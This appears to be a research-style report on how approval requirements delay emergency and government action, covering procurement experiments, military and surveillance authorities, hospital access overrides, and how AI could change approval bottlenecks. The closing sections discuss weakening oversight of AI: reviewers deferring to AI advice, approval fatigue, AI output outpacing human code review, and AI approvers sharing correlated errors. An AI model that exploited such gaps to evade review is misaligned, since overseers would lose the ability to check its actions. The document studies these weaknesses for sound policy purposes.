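The best comparison comes from an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, described in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021). The experiment moved authority from monitors to the officers who buy supplies for government offices. Normally an officer orders something such as printer paper, the supplier delivers it, and the officer sends the paperwork to the local branch of the federal Accountant General, which acts as the monitor. The supplier gets paid only after the monitor approves the purchase, and the monitor can keep asking for more documents.

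In 2014 the researchers randomly assigned 688 offices in 26 districts to four groups, and 587 offices took part. In the group with more autonomy, officers could spend about $1,000 in cash without the monitor's prior approval. For other purchases, a checklist limited which documents the monitor could demand. In a second group, officers who got good value could win bonuses of up to two months' salary. A third group had both the autonomy and the bonuses, and a control group had neither. The autonomy began in the second year, and the researchers compared 11,771 purchases of standard goods from that year.

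Offices with more autonomy paid 8% to 9% less for the same goods, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. With bonuses alone, prices were about 3% lower, a difference that could have been chance. Autonomy also made very long waits for approval rarer. Officers with more autonomy who bought something in July or August, at the start of the financial year, were less likely to wait until the following June for the monitor to approve it.

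Autonomy helped most where monitors were slow. In districts where the monitor had left more than 22% of the first year's approvals until June, autonomy lowered prices by about 13%, and it had no detectable effect elsewhere. This result is less certain than the average effect, because the researchers did not plan the comparison before the experiment and chose the 22% cutoff after seeing the data.

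Giving officers autonomy did not make the goods arrive any sooner. Approval came after delivery, so suppliers waited for payment, and the experiment measures what approval cost in money rather than in lost time. Suppliers may have charged extra for late payment, but this cannot explain the whole price reduction. Even if cash spared them a six-month wait, they would have needed to charge 242% annual interest to account for it. Officers with autonomy also spent 16% more time on purchasing and less on negotiating with monitors. By the researchers' rough estimate, the extra time explains 62% of the price reduction in districts with slow monitors. Much of the cost of a slow approver therefore came from officers spending time on the monitor instead of on purchasing.

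Removing the prior check does not seem to have led to more bad purchases, since extremely high prices did not become more common. But officers knew that auditors could still examine their cash spending after the year ended. VoxDev's *Autonomy* concludes that prior approval probably does more harm than good in many places and recommends rigorous audits afterwards. It also warns that autonomy might attract dishonest officers, which an experiment with existing staff could not test.

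In Bandiera and colleagues' theory of these results, a monitor lowers prices only if the monitor is sufficiently more honest or diligent than the officer, a condition similar to the earlier one for adding an approver. If the two are equally corrupt, suppliers may have to pay two bribes instead of one.

### When discretion helps the wrong firms

A Hungarian reform gave public buyers more freedom to choose suppliers for contracts below a set value. In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2024) finds that this freedom raised prices, led buyers to choose less productive firms, and favoured firms with political connections. Buyers also manipulated contract values to avoid auctions.

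The results may differ because the reforms removed different requirements. Punjab's reform freed officers from some of the monitor's demands, but they still had to collect three quotes for most purchases and take the cheapest. Hungary's let buyers avoid the auction, which reduced competition among suppliers.

Evidence from Italy supports this explanation. In *Rules, discretion, and corruption in procurement*, Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2025) used a confidential database of firms and officials whom Italian authorities had investigated for corruption. Negotiated contracts were associated with corruption only when officials had also limited competition. An earlier version of the paper (2020) suggests that a central monitor restricts discretion where corruption is high. The offices that had discretion were therefore probably less prone to corruption than average, and giving it to every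 office might cause more corruption than the study found.

In *Oversight and Efficiency in Public Projects*, Calvo, Cui and Serpa used data on 262,857 American federal projects to compare those just above and below a budget cutoff, which Delve's *optimizing oversight for improved project delivery* gives as $150,000. Officials actively oversee the contractor's work above the cutoff and skip most checks below it. Oversight increased delays by 6.1% to 13.8% and cost overruns by 1.4% to 1.6%. If the first range refers to days late, a project that would have been 30 days late without oversight was delayed about two to four more days. The comparison assumes that projects on either side of the cutoff are otherwise alike, which would be wrong if officials had set budgets to avoid oversight, as Hungarian buyers did. The checks also involve more than waiting for a signature, so approval itself may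 account for only part of the added delay.

In Peru, officials in half of 200 districts received letters saying that a civil society group was monitoring particular public works with the anti-corruption agency's support. The International Growth Centre's *Guardians of accountability* reports that monitoring substantially lowered costs. It had little effect on whether works were completed. EGAP's *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru* reports that districts finished 85.41% of monitored works and 87.23% of works in the control group. The monitors could expose waste, but the letters did not require anyone to wait for their consent. This suggests that much of the delay from oversight comes from the power to hold up work, although completion rates are a crude measure of time.

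### Minutes in emergency medicine

Emergency medicine comes closer to the urgency of a disaster. *Factors impacting on the activation and approach times* (Tomazin, Vegnuti and colleagues, 2012) covers 6,121 helicopter rescues from nine bases in Austria, Switzerland, Slovenia and Spain, and records how many go-betweens handled a call before it reached the crew.

| Helicopter service | Go-betweens | Average minutes from call to take-off |
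|---|---|---|
| Five non-state bases | 1 | 2.9 to 7.8 |
| Slovenian police | 1 | 10.5 |
| Spanish police, Aragon | 2 | 16.9 |
| Slovenian army, pilots' service | 2 | 17.0 |
| Slovenian army, mountain rescue | 3 or 4 | 16.9 |

Services with more than one go-between were slower, but all of them belonged to the police or army and used their helicopters for other work. The two police services make a fairer comparison. They differ by 6.4 minutes, but the Spanish service covered more than twice the area and its crew was not stationed at the base. The army service with three or four go-betweens was no slower than the one with two, which is hard to explain if every extra person adds a wait. Some go-betweens may also have passed on the call without having to approve anything.

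A clearer case of removing an approver comes from a hospital in Seoul, where emergency doctors could summon the heart-attack team without first consulting a cardiologist. *The appropriateness of single page of activation of the cardiac catheterization laboratory* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2011), a study of that hospital, cites an earlier estimate that skipping this consultation saves 8.2 minutes on average. In the study, emergency doctors summoned the team 117 times, and cardiologists who later reviewed the initial information agreed with them in 105 cases.

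If a consultation would have taken 8.2 minutes and stopped all 12 of the other cases, the 105 patients would have waited a total of 861 minutes, or about 72 minutes for each false alarm prevented. A cardiologist would also have made mistakes, since two of the 12 patients turned out to have a blocked or nearly blocked artery responsible for their symptoms. Six of the 117 calls were unnecessary by every measure in the study's results, although its conclusion gives a higher percentage. The study covers one hospital and has no control group, so it is better evidence on the false alarms than on the time saved.

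### From routine work to a crisis

The 9% figure from Punjab should not be applied to a hurricane or a pandemic. Officers there were buying familiar goods from ordinary suppliers, and a late approval did not delay delivery. In a crisis, an hour's delay may lead to deaths, and a surge in requests can create a queue that is absent in normal times. Both make approval more harmful than it was in the peacetime studies.

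Other differences make approval quicker or more useful in an emergency. Senior officials may answer at once when they know that lives are at stake, as the Pentagon's acting deputy secretary did on the Tuesday after Katrina. Checking purchases beforehand is more useful because unknown sellers appear, more of the offers are bad, and a later audit may recover little of the money. The medical studies involve urgent decisions, but the staff make the same decision every week, whereas a governor may face a catastrophic flood once in a career.

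The conditions that make approval harmful are more likely to apply in other settings than the percentages are. In Punjab, approval did the most harm where monitors could delay a purchase with little consequence for themselves. Approval also prevents little when the approver knows no more than the person asking, as when the British Treasury reviewed orders for protective equipment without knowing how much was in stock.

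### Records that would allow an estimate

A real estimate would require knowing, for every request, when staff sent it, when each approver opened it and decided, when the order reached the people who would act, and when those people were otherwise ready. The opening time separates waiting in a queue from thinking about the request. The readiness time is needed to calculate how long authorization held up action.

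The records would also have to include quick approvals, refusals and withdrawn requests. Finland's helicopter emergency service keeps similar records. *The first seven years of nationally organized helicopter emergency medical services* reports response times and the reasons for 66,638 denied or cancelled dispatches. In 56% of these, further information showed that the patient did not need the helicopter team. Somebody would also have to review a sample of refused approval requests later to check whether the refusals had been right.

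Even complete records would not show what would have happened under another rule. To find out, an agency could send a random half of its less critical requests through an extra approver and compare waits and mistakes between the two halves. If waits follow the exponential pattern assumed earlier, about 100 requests in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the average wait from 20 minutes to 30, or from 20 days to 30. FEMA was submitting about 12 requests a day in the summer of 2025, so it would have reached the 200 needed in under three weeks. It would need more if the requests shared a queue, because one backlog would delay many of them together. Measuring a change in rare mistakes, such as fraud, would take far longer.

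## Which arrangements keep several approvers and lose less time?

Nobody appears to have run a randomized trial comparing approval arrangements in an emergency, so the evidence comes from legal rules, a few recorded uses and some arithmetic. Most of the alternatives keep the approvers but don't make action wait for them. An agency can give permission in advance, collect it afterwards or name substitutes for absent officials. It can also let one person stop an action that several must agree to start, or let staff override the rule subject to a later check.

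### Permission in advance

Federal military commanders may send troops and equipment to a local emergency without first asking the Pentagon. The Department of Defense directive *Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA)* (2010, last amended in 2018) sets the terms of this immediate response authority. A civil authority, such as a mayor, must ask for help, and conditions must be "imminently serious", with no time to get approval from above. Commanders may use only resources already under their control, and only to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage. They may not use troops to compel civilians to do anything.

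The civilian who asks for help and the commander who responds still have to agree. Under the rule, the commander does not need approval from the chain above, which for Hurricane Katrina included six offices. Instead, the commander must notify a Pentagon operations centre immediately and reassess within 72 hours of the request whether the help is still necessary. The response may continue after that if the need remains.

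A Marine battalion in Tampa, Florida, used immediate response authority after Hurricane Milton in October 2024. Parker and Hixson (2025), in *Immediate Response Authority During Natural Disasters*, describe how local officials asked the battalion before the storm to park high-water vehicles at a football stadium. Nobody needed rescuing yet, so the authority did not apply. But the battalion's base was likely to flood, and its commander could move his own vehicles somewhere safer. Twelve volunteers stayed behind with five of the vehicles. They began helping the city's fire service at 6:43 on the morning after landfall. They carried out seven rescues and cleared two roads, and the commander ended the operation the same day.

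Parker and Hixson don't say when the fire service made its request, so the time saved is unknown. For comparison, the Pentagon took about a day to approve two helicopters for Hurricane Katrina. The preparation may have mattered as much as the permission, since vehicles trapped in a flooded base could not have rescued anyone.

### Why commanders held back

Commanders already had this authority in 2005, but after Katrina their superiors had to urge them to use it. Leshinsky (2013), in *Balancing the DoD's Approach to Immediate Domestic Disaster Response*, takes this as a sign that many commanders were unprepared or did not understand their powers. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the need was obvious and confined to one place, and the military used the same authority to send helicopters, ambulances, bomb-detection dogs and a 66-person rescue team.

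The requirement that somebody ask for help is harder to meet in a catastrophe, when local officials may not know what they need. Leshinsky also cites a 2006 survey in which 28% of 183 cities had no support plan with a nearby military installation. Money was another deterrent, because a unit that helped in this way was unlikely to recover its costs, according to *Military Operations*. The current directive bars commanders from delaying or refusing help because the requester can't promise to pay.

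Commanders also risked breaking the law. In 2009, after a shooting spree in Alabama left 11 people dead, a county sheriff asked Fort Rucker, an Army base, for help. The base's commander sent military police to direct traffic around the crime scenes. An investigation later found that they had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military involvement in law enforcement. The commander had thought he was allowed to send them because of what he had seen the military do after Katrina. Leshinsky adds that Congress's research service had concluded that the act did not apply to immediate responses. A commander who knows about this case may well phone headquarters and wait for permission before helping.

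Leshinsky wants clearer rules on who may do what, and where. But according to Federal News Network, Tom LaCrosse, who led the Pentagon's civil support programme, told emergency managers in 2015 that the department had deliberately worded the authority vaguely. He said this let commanders who know their local mayors judge what was needed. A list of permitted tasks would reassure a commander asked for high-water trucks, but no list will cover every disaster. The Pentagon could publish examples of lawful help and leave the rest to commanders' discretion.

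Superiors can also take the permission back. Major General William Walker said the Pentagon did this to him before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, according to The Week's *Pentagon tied D.C. National Guard general's hands before Capitol siege*.

Immediate response authority probably would not have covered the riot anyway, because pushing back a crowd means compelling civilians. The directive's separate emergency authority for civil disturbances fits the situation better. Federal commanders may use it when they cannot get the president's authorization in time and local authorities have lost control. But when Walker proposed sending his troops without approval, his lawyer asked, "What if you get sued?", according to the January 6th Select Committee. Christopher Miller, who had signed one of the restricting letters as acting defense secretary, later said Walker should have gone, though Walker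 could hardly have relied on that at the time. Miller added that he himself had launched reaction forces without approval more than once.

### Act first, apply within a week

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government seek court approval after surveillance starts in an emergency. Normally, the government needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. The court's rules require a proposed application at least seven days before the government wants a judge to consider it, according to a Justice Department report. In an emergency, the attorney general may authorize surveillance at once. Under an emergency clause in *Sec. 1881d*, the government must tell a judge at the time and submit the application within seven days.

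The judge therefore reviews the surveillance up to a week after it begins, rather than a week before. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the law tightly restricts what the government may do with the information it has collected.

Letting a judge ratify emergency surveillance after it starts postpones only the judge's approval. Several others must still come first. In January 2006 Alberto Gonzales, then attorney general, complained that intelligence officers needed the agreement of lawyers at the National Security Agency, then of lawyers at the Justice Department, and finally his own. He was defending a surveillance programme that bypassed the court, so he had a reason to make the emergency procedure sound slow. But the attorney general does have to find that the facts would justify a court order, and somebody has to assemble those facts.

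Officials have occasionally disclosed how often they use the procedure. John Ashcroft, Gonzales's predecessor, told the Senate in March 2003 that he had approved more than 170 emergency requests since the attacks of 11 September 2001. That was over three times the total for the previous 23 years. The *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, counts applications that the court granted, modified or denied, but there appears to be no regular public count of how many began as emergencies. The refusal rate for emergency surveillance is therefore unknown.

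The FISC rarely rejects applications of any kind. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law counts 1,437 orders in 2017. The court rejected 18 applications that year, up from 8, according to emptywheel's *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number of* (2018). If the two counts cover the same kinds of application, that is about one in 80. The court changed far more, and approved only 70% of joint applications in full, down from 79% the year before. The judges therefore mostly correct applications, and in an emergency the correction may come after a week of surveillance.

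The American coronavirus testing policy of February 2020 worked in a similar way and allowed 15 business days to apply. Such arrangements depend on a refusal still having an effect. The British Treasury refused to give retrospective approval for pandemic spending, but this had little effect because the money had already been spent.

### When an approver does not answer

Some actions need a second person's consent beforehand, and that person may be asleep. A quorum can avoid the wait, as the earlier formula showed. A named deputy who takes over if the usual approver doesn't answer within a set time can do nearly as well.

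In the earlier example, each official answers in about five minutes on average nine times in ten, but is hard to reach one time in ten and then takes 155 minutes. If an official hasn't answered after 15 minutes, the request could also go to a deputy with the same response pattern, and either of them could then approve it.

| Rule | Average wait (minutes) | Chance of waiting more than an hour |
|---|---|---|
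| One official | 20 | 6.8% |
| One official with a deputy | 6.9 | 0.5% |
| Any two of three officials | 7.0 | 1.3% |
| Both of two officials | 36.3 | 13.1% |
| Both of two officials, each with a deputy | 10.8 | 1.0% |

The last rule is slower than the quorum, but it guarantees that two particular offices, such as finance and law, each examine the request. Using deputies also takes less work than a quorum, because only about 14% of requests reach a deputy. These figures again assume that each person's availability is independent of the others'.

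The Guard's experience suggests that approval time depends heavily on whether the approver is available. During the Washington protests of June 2020, Walker and Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy were often together, and approval to deploy came within minutes once the protests turned violent, according to Roll Call's *D.C. Guard chief details Pentagon delays during Jan. 6 riot at Capitol* (2021). On 6 January 2021, McCarthy spent 25 minutes from about 3 p.m. assuring members of Congress that the Guard was coming, although he had not yet passed on the order. A deputy with authority to finish the approval could have done so during that time.

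McCarthy told the January 6th Select Committee that at 4:35 p.m. Brigadier General Chris LaNeve had relayed his order to deploy. LaNeve said McCarthy had given the order himself. Walker denied receiving it from either man, and said he would not have taken such an order from a one-star general anyway. Agencies therefore need to tell the people who receive orders, as well as the deputies themselves, who may approve what.

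### One person to stop, several to start

An agency can require several people to approve an action before it begins but let any one of them halt it. Colonial Pipeline's staff had this power to stop work, and the control-room supervisor used it in response to the cyber attack. The arrangement removes the wait for permission to stop, but starting still takes as long as before. It makes sense when continuing by mistake would do more harm than stopping by mistake.

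If any one of three people can stop an action, it continues only when all three agree that it should. With the approvers from the earlier example, this arrangement stops nearly every bad action but also more than a quarter of the good ones. Each additional person who can stop an action makes an unnecessary halt more likely.

Stopping can be the dangerous choice when something else continues to do harm. In Valencia, the flood kept spreading while officials held back an alert they had already written. Airline pilots have a clear rule for when not to stop. Before each take-off, they calculate a speed above which they should continue despite most failures, because too little runway remains to stop.

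Stopping a service can also be much quicker than restarting it, as at Colonial. An agency can limit the damage by deciding in advance who may restart a service, which Ireland's health service had not done. It can also let one person order a short pause, perhaps ten minutes, and require a second person to extend it. Shutting down something people depend on, such as water pumps or a hospital network, should need the same approval as any other dangerous action, unless leaving it running is clearly worse.

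These cases show how the arrangement can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does.

### Opening a restricted record

Hospitals restrict who may read a patient's record, but a doctor treating an unconscious stranger can't wait for an administrator to grant access. Many record systems therefore have an emergency override, often called "break the glass". The doctor sees a warning, gives a reason and opens the record within seconds. The system logs the access so that someone can check later whether it was justified.

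Emergency routes are hard to reserve for emergencies. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital record system. In one month, staff had used the emergency override for more than half of the patients whose records they opened. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that its use was too widespread to count as an exception, and that the log was impractical to audit because it was so large and the recorded reasons were so uninformative. The study is old and covers one system, so its rate may not apply elsewhere.

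Staff who frequently override access controls may be snooping, or their ordinary permissions may be too narrow for their work. If the permissions are too narrow, tighter enforcement would delay treatment. It would be better to give staff ordinary access to the records they regularly need, so that the remaining overrides are few enough to review.

Reviewing a sample also helps, but mainly against repeated misuse. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 overrides a month and each takes three minutes to check. Checking all of them would take 500 hours, while checking a random 5% would take 25. If one employee misused the override 20 times, the sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one misuse, compared with 5% if the employee did it once. Sampling is therefore a weak safeguard against an action that can do great harm the first time, such as sending a false missile alert to a whole state.

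### Matching the rule to the emergency

The best arrangement depends mainly on how fast the harm grows, whether officials can undo the action, and whether they can define in advance when to take it.

| Harm grows over | Can officials undo the action? | Can they define the trigger? | Suitable arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Mostly | Yes | Pre-delegation | Telling people near a river to go upstairs |
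| Minutes | Mostly | No | Override with later audit | Opening a patient's record |
| Minutes | No | Yes | Agreed criteria and a quorum already on duty | Shooting down a hijacked airliner |
| Minutes | No | No | Quorum or deputies, accepting some delay | Using nuclear weapons before an expected attack |
| Days | Mostly | Either | Later ratification | Letting qualified laboratories start testing |
| Days | No | Either | Parallel prior approval, with deputies | Paying an unknown supplier in advance |

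Few actions fit neatly into one row. Officials can switch off a wiretap but can't forget what they heard, so FISA also restricts the use of the information. A contract may be easy to cancel, but cancelling it does little to recover the money if the supplier has disappeared with it. Agencies can also combine arrangements, as immediate response authority does by adding a later review to permission given in advance.

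The trigger is often easier to define than the whole emergency. A county can choose a river level for sending a flood warning, even though it can't list in advance every circumstance that calls for one. Residents of Kerr County, Texas, could have received a local phone alert up to an hour earlier if the dispatcher had been watching the gauge at Hunt and had permission to send a prepared warning once the river reached the level for major flooding. Before choosing the level, the county would need to check how often the river had reached it without endangering anyone.

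## Which delays would shrink, remain or grow if AI systems did the work?

Software could have watched the river gauge at Hunt all night and prepared a warning within seconds of the water reaching a chosen level. But if the county still required a supervisor's approval, residents would have had to wait until the supervisor answered. AI systems can shorten steps that consist of reading, writing and calculating. They do much less to shorten delays that occur because officials are asleep or disagree, and they can lengthen the wait for approval if officials receive more requests than they can read.

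### Detecting the problem and drafting a request

American cities assess storm damage before the federal government decides on aid, and they usually do it on foot with clipboards. Kansas City, Missouri, combined drone images with AI in a one-day pilot described in Government Technology's *Kansas City, Mo., Turns to AI to Improve Disaster Response*. The developer's account, Jeffery's *Twenty Minutes to 96% Accuracy* (2026), states its main claim in its title. Developers tend to publish their best results, but a large time saving is plausible. Carnegie Mellon University also reports models that classify damage to buildings and roads in under ten minutes. Faster assessment gets the request for aid out sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time the president takes to approve it.

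The clearest measurements of drafting come from US Air Force experiments in planning strikes. In one 2025 experiment, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, a general told Breaking Defense (2025). That is 400 times as many plans per minute, but some of the AI plans would not have worked. In a later experiment, 97% of the best AI system's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the human plans, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This compares the best AI system with typical human planners, so it probably overstates AI's advantage.

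A commander still has to choose a plan, and may now have more of them to compare. *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that machines generated 30 times as many options as human teams in the first experiment. That ratio is hard to reconcile with ten machine plans against three human ones, but either figure means the commander has more to read.

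### Checking facts and law

British asylum officials read interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) tested an AI tool that summarizes these transcripts and another that searches the government's information about applicants' countries. The summaries cut the average time to review a transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies that a review normally took about 72 minutes. The search tool saved 37 minutes a case. A check of a sample of decisions found no change in quality. The pilots were small, and officials reported their own times.

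Specialists checked every summary before officials saw it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The 23 minutes do not appear to include the specialists' time. Some officials saved little time because the summaries had no references to specific places in the transcript, so anyone who wanted to verify a statement had to search for it.

A legal opinion described by EIN, an immigration-law information service, objects that both tools write new text for officials to consider instead of just indexing the original. This matters more when several people approve the same action. In the earlier example, each approver passed 20% of bad actions, so two independent approvers in series passed 4%. Suppose both read the same AI summary, which in 9% of cases leaves out whatever makes the action bad, and both approve in those cases. The share of bad actions passed then rises to about 12.6%. Not every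 faulty summary would omit the decisive fact, but when one does, a second approver adds little protection. Giving one approver the original file would restore some independence but slow the answer.

### Steps that depend on people

Ordinary software could shorten several of the remaining steps. It could phone a deputy when an official has not answered after 15 minutes, or send a signed order to everyone who must act on it. The order to the District of Columbia's National Guard took up to 36 minutes to reach its commander, and an electronic order could have arrived in seconds. OpenAI's email to the Australian government lay unread for 35.5 hours, and AI might have helped by sorting the inbox and alerting someone. No one appears to have published measurements of AI routing urgent requests for approval.

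| Step | Likely effect of AI | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Large saving where sensors or images exist | Confirming doubtful alarms |
| Drafting the request | Large saving | Choosing among more drafts |
| Routing | Some saving, often from ordinary software | Inboxes that nobody reads |
| Checking facts and law | Moderate saving | Verifying what the AI found |
| Finding the approver | Small saving | Absent officials with no deputy |
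| Deciding | Uncertain | Judgment, and a longer queue if requests multiply |
| Settling disagreement | Little saving | Conflicting aims and fears |
| Passing on the order | Large saving, mostly from ordinary software | Recipients who doubt the order |
| Executing | Large saving for digital actions, little for physical ones | Moving vehicles, supplies and people |

AI would not have removed the Valencia committee's delay, for example, because the officials had a written warning at 17:45 and could not agree to send it. AI could have offered them a clearer text, but offering ten versions might equally have prolonged the argument.

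Governments may also be slow to get AI tools. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) finds that governance, procurement and IT policies create systematic barriers to adoption. An emergency agency may have to wait for several approvals before it can buy software that saves time.

### When everything else takes nine minutes

Suppose a response takes 180 minutes to prepare and carry out, plus 60 minutes for an official to approve. AI then cuts the 180 minutes to nine, but approval still takes 60.

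| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and execution | 180 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Human approval | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Total | 240 minutes | 69 minutes |
| Approval as a share of the total | 25% | 87% |

The hour of approval used to lengthen the response by a third. Now it makes the response more than seven times as long.

The hour spent waiting for approval accounts for far more of the delay when AI does the work, but that does not make it more harmful. If harm grows steadily, the hour adds the same amount of harm with or without AI, and help still arrives 171 minutes sooner with AI. If harm doubles every hour, the wait doubles it in both cases, but from a much lower level with AI. Harm then rises from about 1.1 to 2.2 times its starting level during the wait, instead of from 8 to 16 times, so the wait adds much less harm than before.

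Before AI, the hour of approval caused a missed deadline only if the deadline fell between 180 and 240 minutes. With AI, it does so if the deadline falls between 9 and 69 minutes. The old response would have missed these shorter deadlines even without the approval step, so people had little reason to complain about it.

Faster preparation can also create authorization delay where none existed. If staff need 90 minutes to prepare and an official takes 60 minutes to decide during that time, the decision adds no delay. If AI cuts the preparation to five minutes, staff wait 55 minutes for the decision.

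Cutting the 180 minutes of work to nine is realistic only when software can carry out the action, such as disconnecting a server. If 60 of those 180 minutes are spent driving and AI cuts the other 120 to six, the response takes 126 minutes, of which approval takes 60, or 48%.

### Twice as many requests

AI may also increase the number of requests, because staff can draft one in seconds and AI systems can ask for permission themselves. The official in the earlier queue example can clear 15 requests a day and answers in a third of a day on average when 12 arrive daily. If AI doubles the requests to 24 a day, the backlog grows by nine a day. After five days, 45 requests are waiting, and the next one will wait three days.

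Even with AI help, the official might not keep up. If summaries cut the time per request by 32%, as in the asylum pilot, the official could clear about 22 requests a day and would still fall behind by two a day. A second official would help only if the two split the requests instead of both approving each one.

Public bodies already report surges of this kind. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other reputable sources attributed more numerous or more complex requests to AI. Some German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused the surges, and they judge the strain moderate so far. These requests came from the public, whereas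 most emergency requests come from an agency's own staff or from other governments.

Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates that if the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year, a one-time doubling of capacity delays the shortfall by 2.6 years. The model is theoretical, and its conclusion depends on review remaining slow. If AI sped up reviewers as fast as it added to their work, they would never fall behind. To show what can happen when reviewers do fall behind, Naito cites evidence that patent examiners who got less time for each application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid.

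### What one company did with its reviewers

Code review is a small-scale form of multi-party authorization. A developer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally approves it before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year by using AI. Developers adopted the tools at different times, so the study could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months.

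Average output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. The study's more cautious estimate is that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold rise. The company also had more people contributing code, so total volume rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
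| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

As the volume of pull requests tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, even though reviewers commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before.

Waits grew modestly, although a queue model would predict an enormous backlog. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to completion. The company avoided longer waits mainly by having software do more of the reviewing and letting some changes through without human review. A government office under the same pressure could report reasonable approval times while its approvers checked less and less.

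It is less clear whether the missing reviews did harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did a rough measure of follow-up fixes, so many of the old reviews may have caught little. But these measures miss some defects, and reversing faulty code is easier than recovering money from a fraudulent supplier. The exact size of the AI effect is also uncertain, because the company had unusually good conditions for using AI and its developers chose when to start.

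Most open-source changes made by people working with AI also received no explicit review, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026). An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, so the extra effort may depend on the project.

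### What hurried reviewers miss

Time pressure does not always make people accept bad advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. Half the images had a time limit. AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger because the experts relied more on the AI.

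More time helps only if reviewers look for the right things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing an AI coding agent, who were confident while missing defects because they ran generic checks. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at keeping their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. But participants facing higher stakes took longer and still tended to defer more to wrong advice, though that difference was not statistically significant. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that money at stake made people more willing to override the AI. The last two studies got different results on stakes, so officials won't necessarily be more careful just because lives depend on them.

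The second of these studies also found that people with AI advice were less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice was wrong. This is worrying for approvals because an approver who is unsure should ask for more information or refuse. Adding an explanation to the advice may not help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI mostly when it was wrong, and did not make decisions more accurate.

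Constant requests for permission can also wear people down. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that long use of AI also erodes the skills people need to oversee it. If they are right, an official who approves 200 sound requests in a row may be badly prepared to notice an unsound one.

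### A dominant cost, or more time to decide?

If AI speeds up preparation, approval could become the main delay, which could be a reason for governments to shorten or remove it. Faster preparation could also give officials more time to decide well. Suppose a river will close the only road in four hours. If staff need three hours to prepare, officials have one hour to decide. If AI does the staff's work in nine minutes, officials have three hours and 51 minutes.

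The UK housing ministry (MHCLG) hopes for something similar in ordinary planning work. Its *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) explains that planners spend weeks reading and sorting public comments before they can begin their analysis. Its later post, *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), describes a pilot meant to free planners for work that requires judgment. Showing that they spent the saved hours on such work would require a record of how they used their time.

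I think the second reading is right when the deadline is fixed and the number of requests stays about the same, as with a hurricane that forecasters can see coming. It is wrong when harm grows every minute, because extra deliberation still does as much harm as before. It is also wrong when an organization uses the saved time to do more, as the software company did. Officials will get more time to decide only if somebody limits the number of requests or sets the time aside for them.

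### AI systems as approvers

A government could let an AI system give one of the approvals. It would answer within seconds at any hour, which would remove the queue and the search for an absent official. The main objection is that it may make the same mistakes as the AI system whose work it is checking.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical patterns. In other research, the correlation for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Some of the overlap is unavoidable, because all sensible forecasters are wrong when something unlikely happens. The three models are no longer the newest.

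Newer models may not be more independent of each other, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

In the earlier example, each approver passes 20% of bad actions. If their approvals of bad actions were as closely correlated as the forecasting errors, two approvers would both pass roughly 16% of bad actions (0.2² + 0.77 × 0.2 × 0.8).

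| Two approvers in series | Bad actions passed |
|---|---|
| Independent | 4% |
| Correlated like human forecasters | 6% to 9% |
| Correlated like the three AI models | 16% |
| Identical | 20% |

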